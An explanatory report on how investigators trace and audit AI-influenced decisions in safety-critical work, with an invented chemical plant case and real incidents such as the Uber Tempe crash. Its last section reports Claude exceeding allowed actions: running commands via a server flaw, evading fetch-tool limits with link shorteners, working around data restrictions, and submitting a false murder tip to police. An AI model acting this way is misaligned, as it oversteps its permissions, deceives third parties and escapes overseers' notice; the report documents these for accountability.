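# Traceability and auditability of AI-influenced decisions in safety-critical workplaces

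## How safety investigations work and where AI enters decisions at work

Work is safety-critical when a failure can injure or kill people. Examples include running a chemical plant, dispatching trains, switching high-voltage lines and directing aircraft. Employers in these fields have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch for hazards, suggest responses and sometimes carry them out. After an accident, investigators have to work out how an input, such as a gas reading, led to an action, such as the opening of a valve. Traceability means, roughly, that they can do this from records. Auditability means that someone other than the operator or the vendor can obtain those records and check them.

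An AI-influenced decision is a decision or action at work that an AI system informed, recommended or carried out, whether or not a person approved it. Some of these decisions involve a safety function, which is meant to prevent or reduce a risk to people's health and safety, such as an emergency shutdown. Others, such as rerouting a train, look like ordinary operations but are still dangerous. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, compared power grids, railways and air traffic control and found similar difficulties in all three. Operators make many decisions quickly, using uncertain forecasts, in networks where one failure can cause others.

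### What an investigation does

*Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divides an investigation into four steps: gather the information, analyse it, identify measures to control the risk, and carry out an action plan. Investigators of air crashes and chemical releases name the steps differently but do much the same. They secure evidence, build a timeline, look for causes and recommend changes.

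Investigators secure evidence first because workers move equipment and refit guards, and witnesses forget. The workbook tells employers to preserve the scene, stopping work if necessary, and to record the position of the machine controls immediately after the event, along with the manufacturer, model number and any modifications. For software, the closest equivalent to a model number is a version number, which can change overnight. At a process plant, much of the evidence is stored on computers. *The ChE as Sherlock Holmes*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists valve positions and control-system data among the things to collect at once. ABS Group's *Investigation Data Needs Checklist* adds work permits, controller set points, software logic and records of changes to the plant, and advises investigators to keep too much rather than too little.

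The timeline puts events in order, from well before the accident to just after it. Investigators rarely finish it in one pass. *The Investigative Process*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how engine data can prompt a new request to the manufacturer while other analysis is already under way. The NTSB tries to complete an investigation within 12 to 24 months, so a company that deletes its data after six months may destroy evidence before investigators know to ask for it.

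The British workbook describes three layers of causes. An immediate cause is the most obvious reason for the event, such as a patch of oil on which a man slips. Underlying causes are the conditions behind it, such as poor maintenance. Root causes generally lie in management, planning or organisation, such as managers never having made safety a priority. Investigators get from one layer to the next by asking "why?" until the answers are no longer meaningful. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) also looks for root causes mainly in safety management, but defines them more broadly, as any factor without which the accident would not have happened. By that definition, one accident can have many root causes, and a software setting can be one just as a lapse in training can.

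Under either approach, "operator error" is unlikely to be a complete explanation, and the Health and Safety Executive regards an investigation that stops there as rarely acceptable. The same reasoning applies to "the AI got it wrong", which identifies an immediate cause at best and doesn't explain what data the system received or why nobody caught the mistake.

An investigation ends with recommendations. The CSB has issued more than 1,000 since it began work in 1998, and its staff track each one until the board votes to close it. A vague recommendation is usually a sign of a shallow investigation. The British workbook gives the example of telling operators to take care not to touch the cutters while a machine runs down. Telling supervisors to read AI recommendations carefully would be similarly vague.

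### Prevention and liability

Safety investigations aim to prevent future accidents, and in some fields the law keeps them separate from court proceedings that decide who is responsible for the harm. In aviation, the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, gives prevention as the sole objective and says that any proceedings on blame or liability must be separate. The US regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties. If a transport disaster is found to be a crime, the local police or the FBI lead the investigation.

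In the United States, different agencies enforce safety rules at chemical plants and investigate the causes of accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency look mainly for rule violations. The Chemical Safety Board, which cannot issue fines, looks for what went wrong even where no rule forbade it. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official interviewed in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), gave worker fatigue and changes of management as examples of what such an inquiry can uncover. The difference between the two approaches is greater for AI because OSHA has no regulations specific to AI in safety programs, as an article for employers in the National Law Review notes. Investigators limited to violations can therefore assess an AI system only against the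 employer's general duties and the older equipment rules.

The CSB may not last. The White House has proposed ending its funding, arguing that it duplicates other agencies' work. But in June 2026 a U.S. House committee backed $14 million for the coming fiscal year, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

Keeping blame out of the first inquiry has a practical benefit, because people talk more freely when they don't fear a penalty. The Health and Safety Executive's workbook gives the example of a worker who admits, after a near miss, to having turned the wrong valve because all the valves look alike. After an actual accident, the same worker might claim not to know how a colleague was scalded, which would not help anyone fix the valves. Still, the same documents often reach both investigators and lawyers. British courts expect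 employers to disclose the circumstances of an accident to injured people who are considering a claim, and according to the workbook, fear of litigation deters some employers from investigating at all. The same fear could tempt a company to log less about its AI system.

### Recorders, logs and audit trails

Transport and process industries adopted recorders so that investigators would not have to rely on memory to establish a timeline. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* describes the two recorders that a large airliner carries. The flight data recorder on a newly built aircraft tracks at least 88 parameters, including time, altitude, airspeed and heading, and some models record more than 1,000 further items, such as flap position and autopilot mode. The cockpit voice recorder captures the crew's speech, radio traffic and sounds such as stall warnings.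 Train recorders store speed, distance, throttle position and brake applications, and US rules require them to keep the most recent 48 hours of data and resist tampering. Ship recorders store position, heading, radar images, alarms and voices on the bridge, along with each rudder or engine order and the response to it.

In industrial plants, a sequence-of-events recorder monitors a set of inputs and records each change of state and its time, often to the millisecond. *Tripping the Alarm*, by the control-system maker Yokogawa, notes that ordinary process data usually carry time stamps to the second, while safety systems often work in milliseconds. If a gas alarm and a valve movement fall within the same second, the coarser stamps cannot show which came first. If the clocks of two systems disagree, there is no point in merging their records.

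All these devices suited machines whose logic was fixed and known. EDT Engineers, a forensic engineering firm, describes a furnace run by a plant's central control system. When a measurement reaches its limit, the system sounds an alarm. If the operators do nothing and the measurement drifts further, the system closes the fuel gas valve and the furnace shuts down. Most such systems also store alarms and valve positions. An engineer who has those data and the limits can work out what the system should have done at every moment and compare that with what it did. If the two differ, a component failed or someone changed the settings. If they match, the fault lies in the design or outside the control system. The recorder didn't have to store the logic, because the drawings and settings already contained it.

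Aircraft and ships also carry microphones because human crews do not follow a fixed logic. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, raises the minimum voice recording on newly built aircraft from 2 hours to 25, because recorders had repeatedly overwritten conversations that investigators needed. For example, after an airliner lined up to land on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco in 2017, investigators had no direct evidence of how the crew made its decisions.

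Most current AI models fit neither arrangement. Their logic is held in numerical parameters set by training, often billions of them, and engineers cannot work out by inspecting these what output a given set of readings will produce. A complete record of measurements and valve positions would still not show how the model got from one to the other.

Other records that the workplace keeps may fill that gap. A log is a time-ordered series of entries that a system writes as events occur. An audit trail is a chronological record, or set of records, that lets someone trace the activities that affected an operation and who carried out each one. An AI system's log might show only that the system produced an output at a certain time, while an audit trail would connect that output with the readings before it and the approval after it, even if these are stored in different systems. Ordinary users should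 also be unable to alter or disable an audit trail, a protection that many logs lack.

### Three ways AI influences a decision

An AI system can inform a decision, recommend one or act on its own. Where investigators have to look for the human role in the decision depends on which of these the system did.

A system that informs supplies a fact or a warning, and a person decides what to do. The National Law Review article gives the example of a factory camera that detects a worker entering a press area without safety glasses. Investigators would want to know what the alert showed, who received it and how fast that person responded. Missing alerts matter too, because employees who assume that the system will catch a hazard may stop looking for it themselves. If the camera overlooks an unprotected worker, there is no record of the lapse unless the system also stores what it did not flag.

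Some AI systems recommend a specific action, which a person accepts or rejects. Mussi and colleagues describe an assistant for power grid control rooms that would suggest remedies when a line is heading for overload. Grid operators are studying this use but have not yet put it into routine service. At present, engineers search for a remedy by hand and test it in simulations. They can change how the grid is connected, shift generation, limit consumption or draw on batteries.

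A grid operator's decision on an AI assistant's recommendation has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 15, the operator has five minutes to judge the recommendation. An approval in the last few seconds is weaker evidence that the operator checked the recommendation than an approval that followed a simulation. The assistant would also learn continuously from operators' feedback, so it could make different recommendations in March and June for the same state of the grid.

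When a system acts on its own, nobody approves the individual action. The National Law Review gives the modest example of a forklift that slows down as a pedestrian comes round a blind corner. Railway operators are exploring a more ambitious rescheduling system that monitors trains and tracks, detects a problem, chooses a response and carries it out. Supervisors review the system's performance and adjust its parameters, such as delay thresholds. They influence any one train through settings they may have chosen weeks before.

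The same software can work in more than one of these ways. Air traffic supervisors split and merge sectors of airspace as traffic changes, and Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed system that could either recommend plans for doing this or put them into effect automatically. After an accident, investigators would need to know which setting was in use at the time, because they could not learn this from a description of the product.

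### An invented case at a chemical plant

Suppose that a chemical plant has closed a valve to isolate a stretch of pipe. The plant has an isolation procedure, a written instruction for closing off equipment before people work on it and for bringing it back into use. It also has an AI system that can recommend valve movements but needs a supervisor's approval for each one. The case is invented, and it runs as follows:

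1. Gas detectors near the pipe send their readings to the AI system.
2. The AI system retrieves an isolation procedure from the plant's documents.
3. Using the readings and the procedure, it recommends reopening the valve.
4. The supervisor sees the recommendation on a screen and approves it.
5. The control system opens the valve.
6. Gas escapes, and a worker breathes it in.

The National Law Review article advises employers to let people make the final decision on stopping or restarting work. This plant did so, and the worker was still harmed. Several explanations fit the six steps equally well. A detector may have read too low. The AI system may have retrieved an outdated procedure, or retrieved the right one and misapplied it. The screen may have omitted a reading that would have made the supervisor hesitate. Each explanation requires a different fix, and investigators could not distinguish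 most of them using data from a sequence-of-events recorder on the alarms and the valve.

Investigators would need three kinds of record. An evidence record holds what went into the decision: the detector data, the retrieved document, the state of the AI system, its output and what the supervisor saw. A policy record holds the rule, procedure, permission or setting that allowed the action, with its version. Here that includes the AI system's permission to propose valve movements and the requirement that a supervisor approve them. A verification record shows who tested, checked or approved what, and when, both before the plant started using the AI system and before the valve opened.

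The isolation procedure belongs in two of these categories, because the text the AI system retrieved is evidence and the version in force that day is policy. If the two differ, investigators can start by finding out why.

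## What traceability means and how it differs from auditability, explainability and reproducibility

Engineers used the word traceability long before anyone applied it to AI. In measurement, it means an unbroken chain of comparisons between an instrument and a known standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds that each comparison needs a stated uncertainty. At the invented chemical plant, a technician would check a gas detector against bottled gas of known concentration. The supplier would have checked that gas against a better reference, and so on up to a national standard. If the certificate for one of these comparisons is missing, the detector may still be accurate, but nobody can demonstrate it.

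In software and safety engineering, traceability means links between a requirement, the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Suppose the plant requires that its AI system never recommend reopening a valve while a permit to work on the pipe is in force. An engineer should be able to trace that requirement to the code that looks up permits and then to the test, and trace any piece of code back to the requirement it serves. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, cites an international standard that defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish such relationships. These links take a lot of work to maintain and tend to go out of date. A trained model makes tracing harder because no line of its code corresponds to the permit requirement. Engineers can link the requirement to training data and tests, but usually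 not to the part of the model that carries it out.

Neither meaning is about a single event. Food traceability comes closer, because companies follow a particular lot through each stage of production. If that lot is contaminated, they can recall it without recalling the others. Accident investigators want to follow a particular decision in much the same way.

### Traceability and auditability in AI governance

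In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes traceability as a principle for computing systems. It requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll compared how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term and derived software requirements from them. He then looked for tools that could meet those requirements and found gaps between what was required and what was available.

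*A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kroll, 2020) treats traceability as a means to accountability, which requires evidence from a system's whole life. It lists specifications and tests from development; inputs, outputs and logs from operation; and performance monitoring after release. At the plant, investigators following this approach would look beyond the six steps from detector to gas leak. They would also ask why managers bought a system that recommends opening valves, and whether anyone had tested it on isolation procedures.

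The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of actions themselves). One of the companion report's ten principles is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. Under this principle, developers should log inputs, outputs, calls to other software and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and the influence of retrieved documents. Companies that use the agent should protect these logs from tampering. When agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer must keep their audit trails consistent.

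This principle combines traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct a decision, with checking by another party. The "authorised party" could be the operator's own safety department, but auditability in the stricter sense means that someone other than the operator or vendor can obtain the records, check that they are intact and test conclusions against them.

Other publications also differ in how they use the term. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) counts auditability as part of traceability. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, groups traceability with reproducibility and explainability under "transparency". *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) merges traceability with comprehensibility (whether anyone still understands the system as a whole) because an organisation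 needs the same competence for both. By contrast, *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes the ability to interpret a model's decisions from the ability to reconstruct how the system used data. A vendor that promises "traceability" in a contract could intend any of these meanings.

The EU's AI Act requires traceability but does not define it. Paragraph 2 of the Act's record-keeping rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires logging that ensures "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The term is not among the Act's 68 original definitions, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, revised one definition and added two on company size, but did not define traceability. The logging duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest,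 so standards bodies still have some time to develop a definition.

### A working definition

A narrower definition than Kroll's is easier to apply when investigating accidents. Traceability here means that someone can recover, from records, the path from input to action in a particular case. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar definition, centred on what produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

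The path from input to action starts before the AI model and ends after it. At the plant, it runs from the gas detectors through a screen and a supervisor to the valve. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs and model versions but miss failures in how people delegate work and exercise oversight. A log that went straight from the recommendation to the valve command would omit the supervisor's approval, the plant's main safeguard. The path can also cross company boundaries, so *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording who sends and receives data, along with system settings and staff actions. The older, measurement sense of traceability matters at the start of the path. If nobody calibrated the detector, investigators can recover its reading but still not know how much gas was there.

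Traceability concerns one particular case, so general documentation cannot substitute for it. The provider may have test results in which the system made the right recommendation 99 times out of 100, but these would not establish what happened on the day of the leak. Kroll's questions about purpose and design still matter for finding root causes, but a plant could answer all of them without knowing which procedure the system retrieved that morning.

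Whether anyone can recover the path depends on the plant's record-keeping as well as on the model, so the same AI system can be traceable at one plant and untraceable at another. Traceability also comes in degrees, as the phrase "a level of traceability" implies, but counting the recorded steps measures it poorly because the missing step may be the one that mattered. Making a log tamper-proof doesn't help with this because, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* points out, such protection does not determine which events the log has to capture.

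The path must also come from records. The supervisor may remember what was on the screen, and investigators should ask, but a stored image of the screen would be much better evidence. Running the model again, known as replay, gives evidence of what the system does under similar conditions, which may differ from what it did at the time.

A decision can meet this definition without being a good one. *From Traceability to Justifiability* distinguishes how the items in a record relate to each other from whether the evidence justified the next step. For example, investigators might trace the recommendation to reopen the valve, without gaps, to a procedure that forbids reopening it, in which case the decision would be traceable but wrong.

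### Four hard cases

A system is explainable if someone can give an understandable account of why it produced its output. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) defines reproducibility as the ability of other people to repeat the steps and, where necessary, get the same outcome. Both differ from traceability and auditability, as variations on the plant's accident show.

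Suppose the plant logs the detector readings, the text of the procedure, the model version and settings, the recommendation, an image of the supervisor's screen, the approval and the valve command. Inspectors have a copy of the log and can check that nobody altered it, but the model is too complicated for anyone to interpret. Investigators can still find out whether the system retrieved an outdated procedure or the screen omitted a reading. If the readings and the procedure were right and the recommendation was wrong, they can establish that too, but they can't explain why the model erred.

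The path can be recovered even with an opaque model in the middle, because the log records what went into the model, what came out and which version was running, so investigators know exactly where the gap is. They accept a similar gap for the supervisor, whose thoughts no log contains, although they can question the supervisor. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, favoured making a system's assumptions and design choices known over explaining each of its behaviours. This could give investigators a lead if, for example, the developers had assumed that isolation procedures never contain exceptions.

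Now suppose the plant kept no log, but the supervisor printed the explanation that came with the recommendation. According to the printout, gas had stayed below the limit for 30 minutes, so the procedure allowed reopening. Nobody can check this explanation without the readings and the procedure, though it is clear and may be true. Even if both statements were correct, they might not be why the model recommended reopening, because language models can give reasons that did not affect their output. The printout could even hinder the investigation, because people may stop looking once they have a plausible explanation.

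Replacing the AI system with a fixed rule would not guarantee that the plant avoids these problems. Suppose the rule is to open the valve once three detectors have all read below 10 parts per million for 15 minutes. Anyone can understand this rule, but the decision to open the valve would still be untraceable if the plant's computers overwrote the readings before investigators arrived. The investigators could infer that the readings were low because the valve opened, but only by assuming that the controller followed the rule, which is one of the things they are trying to find out.

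In another variation, the AI system's vendor keeps a complete and accurate record on its own servers, in a format only its staff can open. The vendor's engineers can recover the whole path, but investigators receive only a summary. In his 2020 talk, Kroll described an audit as an examination of evidence to ensure that it is materially correct, and investigators can't do that with a summary. The vendor may well be honest, but it has a stake in whether investigators blame its model or the plant's detectors.

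| Case | Traceable? | Auditable? | Explainable? | Reproducible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log, uninterpretable model | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the same model can still be run |
| Clear explanation, no log | No | No | Apparently, but nobody can check | No |
| Fixed rule, inputs lost | No | No | The rule is; this decision is not | The rule is; this decision is not |
| Faithful record only the vendor can open | Yes, by the vendor | No | Depends on the model | At most by the vendor |

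Reproducing a result is different from tracing it, though the two are easily confused. Investigators who have lost the original readings might feed the model their best estimates and get the same bad recommendation every time. This would be useful evidence about the model, but it would not establish that the model received those readings when it made the original recommendation. Mahale (2026) warns in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that evidence could be perfectly stable and still track the wrong thing. A result that cannot be reproduced may also still be traceable. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run may produce a different recommendation, but a log of the first run is still a good record of what the model recommended.

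### Tracing an outcome to a person

In moral philosophy, "tracing" means following responsibility for an outcome back to an earlier point. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended this idea to cases with several people and intelligent machines. They wrote mainly about weapons, but also used self-driving cars as an example. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, draws on their theory to discuss clinical decision-support software.

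The theory sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
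- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot is supposed to check that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to. If the pilot skips the check and later cannot prevent a collision, responsibility traces back to the skipped check. Pilots must also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so if one of them failed and the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to that person instead.

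A system with a complete data trail can still fail the tracing condition, because the trail records events and the condition concerns what people understood beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training, so nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The same could happen at the plant. The vendor's engineers might know that the model sometimes misses exceptions in long procedures, and assume that the supervisor will catch these errors. The supervisor might accept responsibility for the valve but believe that the system never misses an exception.

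Even if the log contained every step from the detectors to the valve, along with the supervisor's name, the condition would still fail. The name would partly satisfy a NIST security principle, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, that actions must be traceable to whoever the system is acting for, but it would not establish that the supervisor understood the system. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the related point that involving a person does not guarantee effective oversight, particularly when the system works much faster than people can.

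The condition can also hold when the data trail is poor. Suppose the engineer who wrote the fixed rule for the valve knew that the detectors respond slowly in cold weather, chose the 15-minute wait for that reason and accepted responsibility for the result. The outcome then traces to someone who understood the system, even though the detector readings are lost. Similarly, a drunk driver's responsibility does not depend on whether the car had a data recorder.

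The condition is lenient in that one person anywhere in the chain can satisfy it. A designer who left the vendor years ago might qualify, even if nobody at the plant could have recognised the danger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to help ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is to blame. A safety investigation has a similar aim, and would treat a supervisor's mistaken belief about the AI system as a reason to examine training and management. Its evidence would come from training records, test reports that did or did not reach the supervisor, and documents that assigned responsibility for the valve.

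## What past investigations could reconstruct from machine records

The chemical plant accident is fictional, but investigators have traced real accidents through software in much the same way. The cases below involve a test car, a driverless taxi, a driver-assistance system, a mining truck and AI agents that acted on real websites. They do not show how often reconstruction fails, because they are a selection from incidents that left a public record, and unsuccessful inquiries are less likely to produce detailed reports.

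### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group did all the driving on a mapped route. An employee in the driver's seat monitored the system and was responsible for taking over in an emergency, so for her the crash was a workplace accident. The NTSB published the official findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

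Uber's system stored when it detected an object, how it classified the object, the path it predicted for the object, and what it planned and did in response. Cameras filmed the road and the operator. The tablet she used to report unusual events recorded everything it displayed and everything she entered. Investigators built the following timeline from Uber's data, in which the first detection came from radar and the later classifications from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

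| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
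| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough, when she was about 350 feet away, but it predicted her path incorrectly. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and on a "goal" that depended on how the object was classified. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It therefore represented a woman walking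 steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving along a lane.

The system placed the woman in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. The limit was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed the system to wait one second whenever it detected an emergency. The operator got no alert when that second began. Afterwards, the system would brake up to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

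Investigators with only a log of speeds and brake commands would have learned only that the car failed to brake, which they could have mistaken for a malfunction. They could establish that the system had behaved as designed because Uber also told them the braking rule and the reason for it. They needed both the policy record and the evidence record, in the terms used for the chemical plant.

### The operator in Tempe

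The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. But the tablet's data showed that she had last touched it 19 minutes earlier. Police obtained streaming companies' records, which showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The phone was out of view of the camera facing her, but the footage showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from about six seconds before impact until one second before.

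The video of the road was less reliable. The pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. When police drove the same car towards the site at night, the officer at the wheel could see, from 637 feet away, a colleague in dark clothes standing near the lane with a bicycle. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. If investigators had treated the footage as a record of what the operator could see, they might have decided that nobody could have seen the pedestrian in time and cleared the operator.

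The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Managers could review video of the operators but rarely did. They kept a record only when they found a violation, so Uber could not document how often they had checked. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed video of this operator, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

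### What stayed unclear in Tempe

Some gaps in the Tempe record were small. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel. They also could not determine whether the pedestrian had failed to notice the car or had expected it to brake.

A larger gap is that the timeline shows the system's label for the woman switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but not the reason for any of the switches. The NTSB explained that the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for, but this doesn't explain the switching. Uber did not need the reason to fix the problem. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions whatever the label, so that a wrong label would do less damage.

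Investigators also depended on Uber for the data. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the same investigation, Uber supplied a summary of the relevant events and, on request, a playback of the sensor output. The group that examined the automation consisted of one NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff and an adviser from Volvo. Volvo's modules had separately recorded the car's motion, and those data matched Uber's, but no second device recorded the automated system's classifications. Volvo's collision-avoidance system might have provided a comparison, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, and it recorded nothing.

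Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. Besides keeping the earlier positions, it removed the one-second wait, let the system brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and made the software allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second employee back in the car. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the system identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence for the fix, though Uber ran the simulation and had the most to gain from a favourable result. The NTSB also asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and asked Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

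### Cruise and Benavides

Uber gave the NTSB a dataset that the agency described as comprehensive. In two later cases, the companies had the data, but the people who needed it did not get a full account.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the taxi moved again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over rather than stay put.

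The dispute was over what Cruise had told regulators. The day after the collision, its staff met officials and played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, maintained that Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop. The car's log could not show what had appeared on the officials' screens.

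Cruise's written report to the federal regulator also omitted the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. By then it had recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision.

The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver's foot was on the accelerator while he reached for a phone he had dropped. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.

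Tesla said for years that it could not find this package. A forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs then examined the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the upload. Tesla eventually found the data on its servers and denied hiding it on purpose. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The verdict does not identify which step in the software contributed to the crash.

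The plaintiffs recovered the data only because the car had kept a record of sending it. If an AI vendor's system at the chemical plant sent its records to the vendor and kept nothing locally, investigators might not know what to request.

### A collision at a mine

In August 2014, a driverless haul truck and a water cart collided at a mine in Western Australia, leaving the cart's driver with minor injuries. Trucks like this one follow roads that mine staff map and assign in a control system, so the staff's map work was the first input to the truck's actions. In a 2015 incident report, the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum criticised how the mine managed changes to those roads.

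The truck's own data would be of limited use in finding this cause. They could confirm that the truck had followed its assigned road, but not who had drawn or approved it, or whether anyone had told the people driving nearby. The department wrote its report to warn other mines and did not publish the underlying logs, so other operators could learn from its conclusion about managing changes but could not retrace how the department reached it.

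### Actions that nobody noticed

After a collision, investigators know where and when to look, but software agents can act on outside systems without anyone noticing, even when every step is on record. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups unintended actions by the company's model, Claude, into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world effects.

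One of the forms went to the police. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect.

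Anthropic had kept the transcript, a record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and could reconstruct much of what happened from it. The instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, so the gap was partly in the rules people had written. The model's purpose was harder to determine. Anthropic thought the model had been producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view.

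The police department's records held a copy of the tip, which a filter had marked as spam. The copy confirmed that the tip had been submitted, but the name and contact fields were blank, so it could not have led the police to Anthropic, and only the company could trace it to its source.

According to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told them on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times, or on 8 October after technical checks, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A spokesman for the US Federal Trade Commission, quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), demanded that companies disclose such incidents immediately. A duty to disclose would have shortened only the nine or ten days after Anthropic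 found the tip.

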